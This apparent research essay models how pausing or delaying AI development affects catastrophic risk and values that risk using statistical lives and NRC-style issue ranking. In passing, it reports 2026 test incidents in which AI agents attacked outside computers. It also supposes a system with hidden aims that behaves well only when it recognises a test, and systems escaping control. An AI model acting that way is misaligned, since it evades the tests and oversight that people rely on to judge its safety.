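In the basic model, the best time to pause is at the start, because knowledge gained early helps protect against all later risks. This assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout and that what researchers learn from early systems applies fully to later ones.

Gan relaxes both assumptions for a 12-month pause. During the pause, the computing power freed from AI development goes to safety research, which makes learning about 2.2 times as fast. In the table, the yield either stays constant or triples by the end of the takeoff period, and early knowledge either keeps its full value or loses half of it. The starting risk is always 75 percent.

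| Yield at the end | Early knowledge kept | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once (points) | Fall in risk at the best start (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

A tripled yield alone does not change the best date, because capability rises slowly at first. By month 9.2, AI has covered only about 18 percent of the distance to the final system, and the yield has risen by about 22 percent. When early knowledge also fades, research in that month is worth about 39 percent more against the final system than research at the start, which is enough to justify waiting. Choosing the best date still adds only about three percentage points.

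The AI Futures Project would put much more weight on time late in the takeoff. It thinks a slowdown is worth most then, because the danger is greatest and more capable AI can help with alignment. Gan's table doesn't rule this out, since the yield might rise far more than threefold if AI does much of the research. But the yield would have to rise before the systems in use became too dangerous to study without hurrying.

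Losing early knowledge affects the cost of delay more than the best date does. If half of that knowledge fades by the end, losing the first month's research raises a 75 percent risk to roughly 77 percent, an increase about a third smaller than in the basic model.

### How productive the research has to be

Gan mainly asks whether a regulator can promise to limit both monthly danger and delay. In the example, the combined hazard rate of three companies may not exceed 0.049 a month, and no stage of AI development may come more than 12 months late. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's state hazard is about 57 times the hazard limit, so researchers would have to halve it 5.8 times to meet that limit.

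If all computing power went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole task 17.2 months. Developers have 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. They therefore cannot keep both promises if research productivity is less than 0.57 times Gan's central figure. At 0.69 times that figure, one plan works. The developer spends a year on safety alone, during which its computing power quadruples. It then uses an eighth of that power to follow the original development path and the rest for safety. This plan leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, but customers get nothing for 30 months.

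If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the risk. Cutting the share of computing power that goes to AI development from 50 to 7.7 percent stretches the takeoff period to 30 months and raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer with dangerous systems. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and developers later pass through the most dangerous stages faster. That result assumes that taking a step faster doesn't make it more dangerous, which people who worry about a build-up of unused computing power doubt.

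### Why developers might not take the time

According to Gan's paper on competing developers, the race for commercial leadership is the main reason developers don't slow down on their own, even though a month is worth so much. At the pace set by the race, slowing research slightly reduces cumulative hazard by 0.083 per month of delay. Without the race, each developer would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.0075.

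In that model, three racing developers finish the takeoff in 18 months with a 75 percent risk, while a common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch it to 69 months and lower the risk to 4.1 percent. Gan chose the strength of competition to reproduce the 18 months, so the result offers an explanation for that pace but isn't evidence for it. The explanation also fails if the risk at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, because no strength of competition then produces an 18-month takeoff.

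Safety research can also grow without delaying any stage of AI development. In Gan's paper on computing power, the extra computing power for safety research comes from customers, who lose 11.5 percent of their services during the takeoff, and is concentrated early in that period. The risk falls from 75 to 51 percent in one scenario and from 25 to 14 percent in a less dangerous one.

### When to launch a superintelligence

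Damon Binder published a simpler model in 2021, in which people choose a single date to launch a superintelligent system. If the system is aligned, humanity is safe from then on, and if not, humanity dies out. Waiting gives researchers time to make the launch safer, but something else, such as a nuclear war, might destroy humanity first. According to Bostrom's summary, the best date is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard from these other catastrophes.

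Suppose the background hazard is b a year and the risk of the launch falls at a rate of r a year. The chance of success is the chance of surviving until the launch times the chance that the launch goes well. It is highest when the launch risk has fallen to

**b ÷ (b + r).**

If the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year and the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, people should wait until the launch risk is about 1 percent. With a background hazard of 1 percent a year, they should launch when the launch risk is about 9 percent.

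Bostrom's 2026 paper uses similar reasoning but counts ordinary deaths against waiting. He includes only people alive today, and this choice largely determines the results. In his model, 1 in 40 of them die each year before superintelligence is launched, and 1 in 1,400 die each year after a successful launch, because superintelligence cures disease and ageing. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise average life expectancy at any risk below 97 percent.

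When people can wait for safety to improve, the formula in Bostrom's appendix gives these waiting times.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

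Waiting is often pointless when safety progress is very slow, and a long wait is unnecessary when it is very fast. With progress of 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent, compared with about 1 percent in Binder's example, which uses the same rate. The difference comes almost entirely from what counts as a loss from waiting.

In the model, if researchers lose a year of work just before that launch and the date doesn't move, the risk rises from about 18.6 to 20.7 percent. If the launch is postponed by a year instead, about 2.5 percent of people die during the wait who would otherwise have had an 81 percent chance of a very long life. The two losses are nearly equal, as expected when the launch is set for the best date.

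The death rate looks too high for short waits. Bostrom chose 1 in 40 a year because people alive today have about 40 years left on average, but the paper's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year. At that rate, and with the same safety progress, waiting would be worthwhile until the risk fell to about 6 percent instead of 19. The gap between the two death rates would narrow during a long wait, as today's population aged.

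### Safety progress that comes in bursts

The assumption that progress is constant is the weakest part of that calculation, and Bostrom replaces it with a series of phases. Progress is moderate until the dangerous system exists, because researchers can only study its predecessors. It is then very fast for weeks or months, because they can test the real system and use it to help with their research. It stays fast for about a year, returns to roughly its earlier rate for several years, and finally becomes very slow.

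With these phases, the best plan is often to pause for a few months or years after the system exists but before releasing it widely. In some cases it is worth reaching that point sooner, so that the most productive research can start. Losing a month of research just after the system exists would then do much more harm than losing one today.

The two models assume different things about a system that developers are holding back, which is why this result appears to conflict with Gan's finding that late pauses are harmful. Gan's model assumes the system is in use and could escape control at any moment, while Bostrom's assumes the main danger during the pause is that people keep dying of other causes, though one version doubles the death rate to allow for a more dangerous world. Bostrom's plan therefore requires developers to contain the system while they study it, which is hard to take for granted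 after the 2026 incidents in which agents attacked outside computers during tests.

Another version adds safety tests. The initial risk is one of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, but researchers don't know which. They run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by a fifth. A system with a 30 percent risk fails a test 30 percent of the time. A system that starts at 20 percent passes its first three tests about two times in three, while one that starts at 80 percent does so about one time in ten. The tests can catch a terrible system but can't distinguish a good one from a mediocre one. They still help, because developers can launch early after good results and wait after bad ones. The benefit disappears if developers launch regardless of the results, or if a system with hidden aims behaves well only when it recognises a test.

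### Objections to the launch models

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom attacks Bostrom's choice to count only people alive today, and points out that some of Bostrom's cases favour an immediate launch even at a 95 percent risk of disaster. Bostrom states the restriction openly and says his paper doesn't support any particular policy. Haggstrom isn't satisfied, because readers could easily take the conclusions as advice while Bostrom can still disown them.

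Haggstrom also objects that the model measures well-being and mostly leaves out what people want. Many people would refuse a large risk of human extinction in exchange for a chance at a thousand-year life, and Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone launches a superintelligence. These are strong objections to using the waiting times as policy, but weaker objections to how the model treats safety research, since the same equations work with a different estimate of the harm from waiting.

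The models also leave out how a pause would come about. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to less careful countries or secret military projects, or a pause that came too early might make people unwilling to accept a later one. A developer that uses part of its lead to take extra precautions avoids many of these problems, but such leads are short.

### Calendar time and research time

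Even a pause that goes to plan may not delay dangerous systems by much. By Lifland's figures, Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks to one training run sets dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two or three days. The effect is small because staff can keep finding better methods during the delay and use them when the run starts.

By Gan's numbers, stopping all AI development for six weeks at the start of the takeoff while safety research continued would lower a 75 percent risk to about 70.9 percent. A stop of two and a half days would lower it only to about 74.8 percent. Today's systems haven't reached the start of Gan's takeoff period, so neither figure is an estimate of what Anthropic's decision achieved. The postponement could also do more good than a two- or three-day delay alone would if it frees people and chips for safety work.

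A partial slowdown falls between these cases. In Gan's model, halving the share of computing power that goes to AI development lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 22.1 rather than 36, because computing power doubles every six months and halving it at any given moment slows research by only about 30 percent.

Rules that apply to every new model can achieve more than a single long postponement can. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Lifland expects that doing this throughout the takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

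The increase from 75 to 77.9 percent applies only if the whole field of safety research learns nothing for a month. If a team responsible for a tenth of the learning stops for that month and everyone else carries on, the increase is about 0.3 percentage points, or less if others would soon have made the same discoveries.

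## Valuing a catastrophe

The models of hidden misalignment give the cost of delay in percentage points of risk. To value that added risk, an estimator has to multiply it by the loss if the catastrophe happens. If the catastrophe kills people, that loss is the number of deaths times a value per life. But some AI catastrophes might leave survivors. Gan's models count any irreversible loss of human control as a catastrophe, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) includes futures in which people live on in permanently much worse conditions. Anyone who values only deaths has to estimate how likely the catastrophe is to be fatal, and will miss the harm to survivors. The examples below assume that everybody dies.

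### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the total amount a group of people would pay to prevent one expected death among them. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* gives an example in which 100,000 people would each pay $50 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying. That risk amounts to one expected death in the group, and together they would pay $5 million to avoid it, so the value of a statistical life is $5 million. This is based on what people would pay to avoid a small risk, and it does not mean that any of them would accept $5 million in exchange for certain death.

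US agencies use higher figures. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because prices and incomes have risen.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) values a life at a round $10 million. Avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is then worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 a person, more than US yearly income per person of about $85,000. People could still pay it, because it would protect some 40 remaining years of life and they could spread the payments over a decade or two. But a 1 percent risk is a thousand times larger than the risk in the $50 example, and people probably pay less per unit of risk once the payments take up much of their income.

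### How much to spend on AI risk

Jones's model has a single danger of extinction, which comes after ten years. In the main version, the risk is 1 percent if nobody spends anything on safety, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, and each further year's GDP would remove half of what was left:

**remaining risk = 1% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5ⁿ),**

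where n is the total spending in years of GDP. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year and gives no weight to future generations. The table shows the best level of spending in this version and when one assumption changes.

| Change in assumptions | Best spending (percent of GDP a year) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| The risk is 0.5 percent | 8.3 |
| The risk is 2 percent | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
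| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs. The average was 8.1 percent of GDP. About a third of the runs gave zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it, and 65 percent gave at least 1 percent of GDP. Gilson (2026) puts 1 percent of GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

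These results look too high by Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to include the benefit of ten years of safety spending but the cost of only one. With the full cost included, the best level of spending in the main version is zero, because even the first $850 a person buys only about $350 worth of safety.

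Jones's broader conclusion may still be right. The assumed risk of 1 percent is well below AI researchers' median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. At a 5 percent risk, with the full cost included and everything else unchanged, the best level of spending is about 8 percent of GDP a year. Spending would also be worthwhile at lower risks if the first few billion dollars achieved much more than the model assumes, which is plausible for a field as small as AI safety.

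Growiec and Prettner also find that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large investments in safety. If the risk can't be reduced to zero, the decision-maker in their model would often prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. This depends on assuming a limit to how much better off extra wealth can make people. Without that limit, enormous wealth can outweigh a risk of extinction.

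Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk, but questions whether people value extinction as the sum of individual deaths. Chevalier compares this risk with that from asteroids. On a generous count, the US has spent $3 billion on asteroid defense, and Chevalier guesses that this lowered the ten-year chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population by 1.2 in 100,000. That spending prevents about 4,000 expected deaths at roughly $0.75 million each, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Chevalier takes as Jones's benchmark.

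People may care less about extinction than the sum implies, or find tiny probabilities hard to judge. Countries also have a reason to let others pay, since deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. Chevalier expects this problem to be worse for AI, where a country that holds back also gives up economic benefits. The low spending is therefore weak evidence about how much preventing extinction is worth.

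### A tenth of a percentage point

Suppose a delay raises the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the US population at 342.6 million and the world's at 8.2 billion, so the delay causes about 343,000 expected deaths in the US and 8.2 million worldwide. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* gives an average value of $2.7 million per life worldwide, in 2022 dollars.

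| Who counts | Value per life | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| US population | $14.2 million (US official figure) | $4.9 trillion |
| World population | $2.7 million (OECD world average) | $22 trillion |
| World population | $14.2 million (US official figure) | $116 trillion |

The last figure is roughly the world's annual economic output. It assumes that everyone would pay as much for safety as Americans do, although most people have far less money. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) estimates an average value of $107,000 per statistical life in the poorest group of countries and $6.4 million in the richest, a sixtyfold difference.

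The OECD recommends a different value for each country by default, in proportion to income. The argument for this is that a poor country shouldn't have to spend money on safety that its people would rather spend on food or schools. The argument against it is that willingness to pay partly measures wealth. A dollar matters more to a poor person, who may offer less for safety but value their life just as much as a rich person does.

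In 1995, a report by the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, suggested valuing lives in proportion to national income. The governments of poor countries objected to the implication that one American life was worth about 20 Indian ones. The panel's third report noted that many analysts found it unacceptable to use different values for an international policy, and instead used an average for every country.

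For extinction, valuing lives in proportion to each country's income gives the same total as using the population-weighted average for everyone. The choice matters when a catastrophe kills a larger share of the population in some countries than in others. Applying the US figure to the whole world makes the total about five times as large.

### People who don't exist yet

Extinction also prevents all future generations from being born. Some argue that only people alive now should count, as in Bostrom's 2026 paper on when to launch a superintelligence. Supporters of this view say that somebody who never exists can't be harmed by missing out on life. If the catastrophe comes in 2060, a strict version of the view has the awkward result of ignoring the deaths of everyone born between now and then.

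Another position is to count future people but discount them, so that a life counts for less the later it comes. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a life 100 years from now counts for about a nineteenth of a life today, and one 500 years from now for less than a two-millionth.

Economists have good reasons to discount future money, since people can invest what they have now and an extra dollar will matter less to them if they are richer later. It is much less clear why a death should matter less because it happens later, and the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called discounting later well-being "ethically indefensible" in 1928. The OECD's procedure partly avoids the problem by raising the value of a life in line with income before discounting it. If incomes grow by 2 percent a year and the discount rate is 3 percent, the value assigned to a life falls by only about 1 percent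 for each year further in the future.

The third position counts all possible future lives equally. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom estimated that humanity could support so many people by settling the surrounding galaxies that every second of delay would lose trillions of possible lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so he concluded that safety matters far more than speed. On a utilitarian view, a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

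The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that surviving this century doesn't secure a long future if the risk of extinction is high now and remains similar in every later century. With a 20 percent risk each century, humanity can expect to last only about 450 more years. The huge numbers therefore hold only if the risk soon falls to almost nothing and stays there. An aligned superintelligence might achieve this, as Binder's launch model assumes, but that is a large assumption.

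The table applies these positions to the same rise of 0.1 percentage points. It assumes 130 million births a year, close to the current number, and counts people alive today in full. At a constant discount rate, the discounted total of future births is 130 million divided by the rate. A constant yearly risk of extinction works the same way.

| Who counts | Expected lives lost |
|---|---|
| People alive now | 8.2 million |
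| Also future people, discounted at 3 percent a year | 12.5 million |
| Also future people, discounted at 1 percent a year | 21 million |
| All future people equally, with a 20 percent extinction risk every century | 66 million |
| All future people equally, if humanity would otherwise last a billion years on Earth | 130 trillion |

The first four estimates differ by a factor of eight, while the last is about two million times as large as the fourth. The estimate can therefore depend far more on whether survival now secures a very long future than on the choice of discount rate. Jones's version with one future generation only triples the loss, because it adds as many people as are alive today, each with twice as much life ahead as an average adult.

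On the last row's assumptions, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 16 billion would be worth as much as saving 8.2 million people for certain. Some philosophers accept this, while others take it as a sign that something is wrong with multiplying tiny probabilities by huge values. In practice, nobody could tell whether a research project had changed the risk by that much, or even whether it had raised or lowered it.

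### Losses with fat tails

Catastrophes also vary in size, from a large cyberattack to the end of civilisation. A distribution of losses has a fat tail if the probability falls slowly as the losses get larger. The table compares two invented distributions. Each tenfold increase in the loss makes it 100 times less likely in the thin-tailed distribution, but only five times less likely in the fat-tailed one.

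| Loss | Yearly chance, thin tail | Expected cost ($ million) | Yearly chance, fat tail | Expected cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10% | 100 | 10% | 100 |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 10 | 2% | 200 |
| $100 billion | 0.001% | 1 | 0.4% | 400 |
| $1 trillion | 0.00001% | 0.1 | 0.08% | 800 |
| $10 trillion | 0.0000001% | 0.01 | 0.016% | 1,600 |
| **Total** | | **111** | | **3,100** |

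With the thin tail, the $1 billion losses account for 90 percent of the expected cost, and a few decades of records would show how often they happen. With the fat tail, the estimate depends mostly on the events people know least about. More than half of the expected cost comes from a loss that happens about once in 6,000 years, and adding a $100 trillion loss on the same pattern would roughly double the total.

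The economist Martin Weitzman showed in a 2009 paper on climate change that the expected cost can be infinite. People have too little experience of extreme outcomes to know how much they vary, and allowing for this uncertainty makes the tail fat, meaning that the probability of worse outcomes falls slowly. In the standard economic formula, the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption falls towards zero. If that value rises faster than the probability falls, the expected cost keeps growing as the analyst includes worse outcomes.

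The main reply, from economists including William Nordhaus and Robert Pindyck, is that the expected cost is infinite only if the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people get poorer. Pindyck showed that with a limit, the expected cost is finite, and that a thin-tailed risk can sometimes justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. A limit is reasonable, since people accept small risks of death for ordinary sums of money, which they wouldn't do if dying were infinitely bad. But a finite estimate can still depend mostly on the worst outcome, and if that outcome is extinction, its cost depends on how many future people are counted.

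### Reporting the probability and the value separately

A single dollar figure combines a forecast with a moral choice. A cost of $22 trillion could mean that the risk of extinction rises by 0.1 percentage points, using the OECD's world average for the value of a life, or by 0.019 points, using the US figure. Better evidence might show which forecast is closer to the truth, but it won't settle whether to count future people.

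A useful report would therefore read: "A one-year slip raises the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. That is 8.2 million expected deaths among people alive today, a loss of $22 trillion at $2.7 million per death." Readers who disagree with the $2.7 million figure can substitute their own. Comparing two delays that raise the risk of the same catastrophe doesn't require a dollar value, because adding 0.3 percentage points is three times as bad as adding 0.1.

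Leaving out the value can also mislead people. In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency said it would stop putting a value on the health benefits of reducing two major air pollutants, because the estimates were too uncertain. Robinson, in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, objects that this gives the false impression that the benefits are zero. For one earlier rule, the agency had expected costs of about $590 million in 2032 and benefits of more than $22 billion. Even if the true benefits were a tenth of that estimate, they would still be well above the costs.

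## Using the estimates to decide which problem to work on first

A funder with one research team and several open problems can rank them by dividing each problem's cost of delay by the time it would take to solve, then start with the highest result. Product developers often use this rule, known as CD3 (cost of delay divided by duration) or WSJF (weighted shortest job first). Ranking by cost of delay alone can be a mistake, because a long task delays all the tasks after it. Black Swan Farming's *Comparing Cost of Delay approaches* recommends CD3 over the common method of dividing a task's value by the effort it takes, which ignores how the value changes with time.

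### Smith's rule

The rule comes from factory scheduling. In 1956, Wayne Smith proved that it gives the lowest total cost when one machine does one job at a time and each unfinished job costs a fixed amount per day. Here is an invented example with one team and three AI safety problems.

| Problem | Cost of delay ($ million a month) | Duration (months) | Cost of delay ÷ duration |
|---|---|---|---|
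| A | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 30 | 24 | 1.25 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 3 |

By Smith's rule, the team should take C, then A, then B. It would then solve them after 1, 7 and 31 months, and the total harm in the meantime would be 3 × 1 + 12 × 7 + 30 × 31 = $1,017 million. If the team instead starts with B, which does the most harm per month, and then does A and C, the total is 30 × 24 + 12 × 30 + 3 × 31 = $1,173 million.

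The proof needs only two neighbouring tasks. Suppose the team does X just before Y, and we swap them. Y now finishes earlier by X's duration, X finishes later by Y's duration, and no other task moves. The swap saves money if

**Y's cost of delay × X's duration > X's cost of delay × Y's duration,**

which is the same as saying that Y has the higher ratio. Any order that doesn't run from the highest ratio to the lowest contains a neighbouring pair worth swapping, so it can't be the best. In the example, moving A ahead of B saves $108 million, moving C ahead of B saves $42 million, and moving C ahead of A saves $6 million. Together these make up the $156 million difference.

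Duration here means the time the team spends working on a problem. If developers then take two years to adopt each solution, the harm in those years is the same whatever order the team works in, so it doesn't affect the ranking. But other teams' work does affect the ranking. If another lab is also working on A, and a month's delay by this team delays the solution by only half a month, A's ratio falls from 2 to 1 and the team should do B first.

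### When the harm is not steady

The proof assumes that each problem costs the same amount for every month of delay. Some problems do no harm until later, and these can often wait. If A were harmless until month 30, the order C, A, B would cost $933 million, while C, B, A would cost $765 million.

A fixed deadline causes more trouble because the right order then depends on the date, which the ratio doesn't include. Suppose the team has to choose between A and a two-month task D, which prevents a single loss of $60 million if the team finishes it by the deadline. If the deadline is month 10, the team should do A first, at a cost of $72 million, because it can still finish D in month 8. Doing D first would cost $96 million. If the deadline is month 7, the team should do D first, because doing A first would miss the deadline and raise the cost to $132 million.

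Planners sometimes sort tasks by their pattern of urgency alone, which can produce a much worse order. Black Swan Farming compares a task that loses a constant $900,000 a week with one that loses $100 a week, rising by $100 every week. The second looks more urgent on a chart without a scale, but its weekly loss would take about 173 years to reach that of the first.

When the harm from delay changes over time, the safest method is to add up the harm for each possible order of tasks. Three tasks have only six orders, and a computer can check all 3.6 million orders of ten tasks.

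### Research that may fail, shared tools and several teams

If B has only a 50 percent chance of success, its ratio falls from 1.25 to 0.63. But researchers can often find out early that an approach won't work. If a three-month pilot would show whether B will work, the expected duration is 3 + 0.5 × 21 = 13.5 months, and the ratio rises to 1.11. If the pilot succeeds, the remaining work has a ratio of 30 ÷ 21 = 1.43, so the team should recalculate as it learns more.

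Shared prerequisites are easy to undervalue. Suppose a new testing tool takes four months to build and prevents no harm by itself, but the team needs it for two other tasks, each of which takes two months and has a cost of delay of $10 million a month. The tool alone has a ratio of zero, but the three tasks together have a ratio of 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5, so the team should do all of them before A.

With several teams, the rule can fail even when costs are steady. Suppose two teams share two one-month tasks, which each cost $11 million for every month they are unfinished, and a two-month task, which costs $20 million a month. The short tasks have slightly higher ratios of monthly cost to duration, so the rule puts them first. But then one team sits idle while the other finishes the long task, and the total cost is $82 million. If one team starts the long task at once, the total is $73 million. Teams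 also have different skills. Specialists in browser security can't simply switch to working on hidden misalignment, so each group may need its own list.

### Ranking hidden misalignment

In the deadline model, hidden misalignment has no steady monthly cost, so a funder should compare whole schedules.

Suppose one team could start work on either problem in January 2027, and would need one year to solve prompt injection and two to solve hidden misalignment. For prompt injection, we use the central estimate of the harm and assume that a remedy would save $480 million a year and that AI use doesn't grow. For hidden misalignment, we use the deadline model's invented arrival dates and its 10 percent chance of catastrophe.

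| Order | Prompt injection solved | Hidden misalignment solved | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection first | Start of 2028 | Start of 2030 | 3.5% |
| Hidden misalignment first | Start of 2030 | Start of 2029 | 1.5% |

Working on hidden misalignment first leads to an extra $960 million in harm from prompt injection but lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. It is the better choice if the catastrophe would cost more than $48 billion ($960 million ÷ 0.02). If the research has only a 10 percent chance of success, that threshold rises to $480 billion. Human extinction would be far worse than a loss of either size, so the funder doesn't need to settle how many future people to count.

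The time needed to solve hidden misalignment matters more. If it takes ten years instead of two, the solution comes after the dangerous systems arrive, whichever problem the team works on first. If all the danger comes when those systems arrive, the team should start with prompt injection. But if the danger continues at 4 percent a year until somebody solves hidden misalignment, delaying that solution by one year adds about 3 percentage points of risk. Starting with hidden misalignment would then delay the prompt injection remedy by ten years, at a cost of $4.8 billion, and would be worthwhile for any catastrophe costing more than about $160 billion.

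### How the US ranked nuclear safety problems

From 1983 to 1999, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used a formula to rank safety problems. *Prioritization of generic safety issues for nuclear power plants* explains that the agency couldn't work on everything at once. Its staff had sorted the problems by engineering judgment in 1977 and tried a points system in 1979. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant that year raised many new problems, they decided the points were too subjective. In the 16 years it used the formula, the agency processed about 836 "generic issues", mostly possible weaknesses shared by several reactors, according to the NRC's *Appendix G*. It left dangers that might need immediate action out of the ranking.

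The NRC's *A Prioritization of Generic Safety Issues* (1984) gives each issue a score:

**S = N × F × T × D ÷ C.**

N is the number of reactors, F is the reduction in accidents per reactor per year, T is the reactors' average remaining life in years, and D is the radiation dose to the public from one accident, in man-rem. A dose of 1,000 man-rem could mean 1,000 people receiving one rem each. C is the combined cost of the solution to the NRC and the industry, in millions of dollars.

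Each year without the solution shortens T by one year, so N × F × D is the cost of delay in man-rem per year. But the NRC divided by money, not by time as Smith's rule does. An issue that took ten months to resolve could therefore get the same score as one that took ten years, although a team should normally do the quicker one first. Staff could account for the expected time only when they used their judgment to adjust the ranks.

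The score was also less important than the total reduction in risk. An issue always ranked High if solving it would prevent more than any of these amounts:

- 1,000 man-rem per reactor over its remaining life
- 50,000 man-rem across all affected reactors
- one core melt per 100,000 reactor-years
- five core melts per 10,000 years across all affected reactors

Below these thresholds, the score could change the rank.

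| Risk reduction as a share of the High threshold | Rank |
|---|---|
| 10 to 100% | High if S is at least 3,000, otherwise Medium |
| 1 to 10% | Medium if S is at least 100, otherwise Low |
| 0.1 to 1% | Low if S is at least 10, otherwise Drop |
| Below 0.1% | Drop |

The NRC's *Appendix C*, as it now appears on the agency's website, has two apparent misprints. It gives "11000" man-rem per reactor instead of 1,000, and it gives the cutoff for dropping issues as 1 percent of the High threshold instead of 0.1 percent. The 1984 figures are the ones to use with this method.

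### Backup generators that did not start

The NRC's *Item B-56* concerns the diesel generators that power a reactor's safety systems when outside electricity fails. They were starting about 94 percent of the time, while the goal for new plants was 99 percent. The analysis assumed that a quarter of the generators would improve from 93 to 97 percent and another 5 percent from 90 to 97. This would prevent 65,000 man-rem at a cost of $47.1 million, so the score was about 1,380 man-rem per million dollars.

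On that score alone, the issue would have ranked Medium, but the total was above 50,000 man-rem, so it ranked High. The improvement would also save the industry an expected $30 million in accident damage. Subtracting these savings from the cost raises the score to 3,800, which also ranks High.

The NRC described the problem in 1978 and declared it resolved in June 1993. If the reactors had about 29 years left on average, as in a similar analysis of backup pumps, each year of delay reduced the total benefit by about 2,250 man-rem. Ten years of delay would have reduced it by about a third. The actual loss was probably smaller, because the agency issued interim guidance on the generators in 1984.

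*Guidelines for Nuclear Power Plant Safety Issue Prioritization Information Development* (Andrews, Gallucci et al., 1983) had estimated the risk reduction at 58,000 man-rem, with a range from 0 to 2.4 million. On risk reduction alone, the issue could have ranked anywhere from Drop to High.

In the NRC's pump analysis, *Issue 93*, one guess could change the rank. Hot water was leaking backwards into emergency pumps and turning to steam, which could disable them. Staff assumed that if two pumps failed this way, the third would fail 10 percent of the time. On that assumption, the solution would prevent 12.5 man-rem per reactor per year, or about 32,000 over the lives of 90 reactors. At a cost of $11.6 million, the score was about 2,800, just below the threshold for High. Raising the 10 percent to 33 percent tripled the benefit and put the issue well above the threshold. Because of this uncertainty,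 the NRC ranked the issue High.

Leaning towards the higher rank is reasonable for one issue, but doing so for every issue favours the problems people understand least. The estimates also overlapped. The NRC warned that adding up the core melts prevented by resolving each of its human-error issues might give twice as many as human error caused.

### Why the NRC stopped ranking

A 1993 revision of the NRC's *A Prioritization of Generic Safety Issues* raised the risk thresholds because many issues had taken up time without leading to new rules. Only 3 of the 27 resolved Medium issues and about half of the High ones had led to regulatory action. Some plants had made improvements voluntarily, but for Medium issues the benefits were usually marginal.

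A high rank didn't guarantee quick work either. In 1998, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which independently advises the NRC, complained in *SECY-98-001, Mechanism for Addressing Generic Safety Issues* that one High issue had been open since 1983 and that the agency had no adequate schedule for finishing the rest. The committee also doubted that some "resolved" issues really were.

The agency hired the consultants Arthur Andersen to help review the programme, and Travers (1999), in *Pilot Study for Draft Management Directive 6.4, "Generic Issue Program"*, announced a trial of a new procedure. Travers doesn't explain why the agency dropped the four ranks. One reason may be that they were no longer very useful, since only 15 issues were still open in 1998 and staff planned to rank just two or three new ones a year. According to the NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues*,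 the agency afterwards treated every issue that passed its screening as highly significant. The NRC kept much of the arithmetic, because the screening still used thresholds for risk and cost.

### How AI safety priorities are set

No AI safety funder or government institute appears to publish a comparable list with a cost of delay or an expected risk reduction for each problem. Cook and Corlouer's model, for example, covers how much funders should spend each year, but not which problem they should spend it on. OWASP ranks the security risks of language-model applications, but mostly by practitioners' votes, a method closer to the NRC's engineering judgments of 1977 than to its later formula.

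One person could produce a list like the NRC's for 50 AI safety problems in two to three years, given the two to three weeks of staff time that Andrews and colleagues allowed per issue. But the nuclear analysts started from detailed models of how accidents could happen at two real reactors and could change one failure rate at a time, while AI safety researchers have no such model of a catastrophe.

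Broad ranks might not be broad enough for AI either. The range for prompt injection is nearly as wide as the thousandfold gap between the NRC's thresholds for High and Drop. Hidden misalignment resembles the problems outside reactors the advisory committee discussed, such as those involving nuclear materials. Staff could estimate an accident's consequences but not its frequency, so they couldn't use the formula. The committee told them to keep ranking by consequences until they had something better. For AI, that would put every problem that might end in extinction at the top, no matter how unlikely the catastrophe was or how little the research would help.

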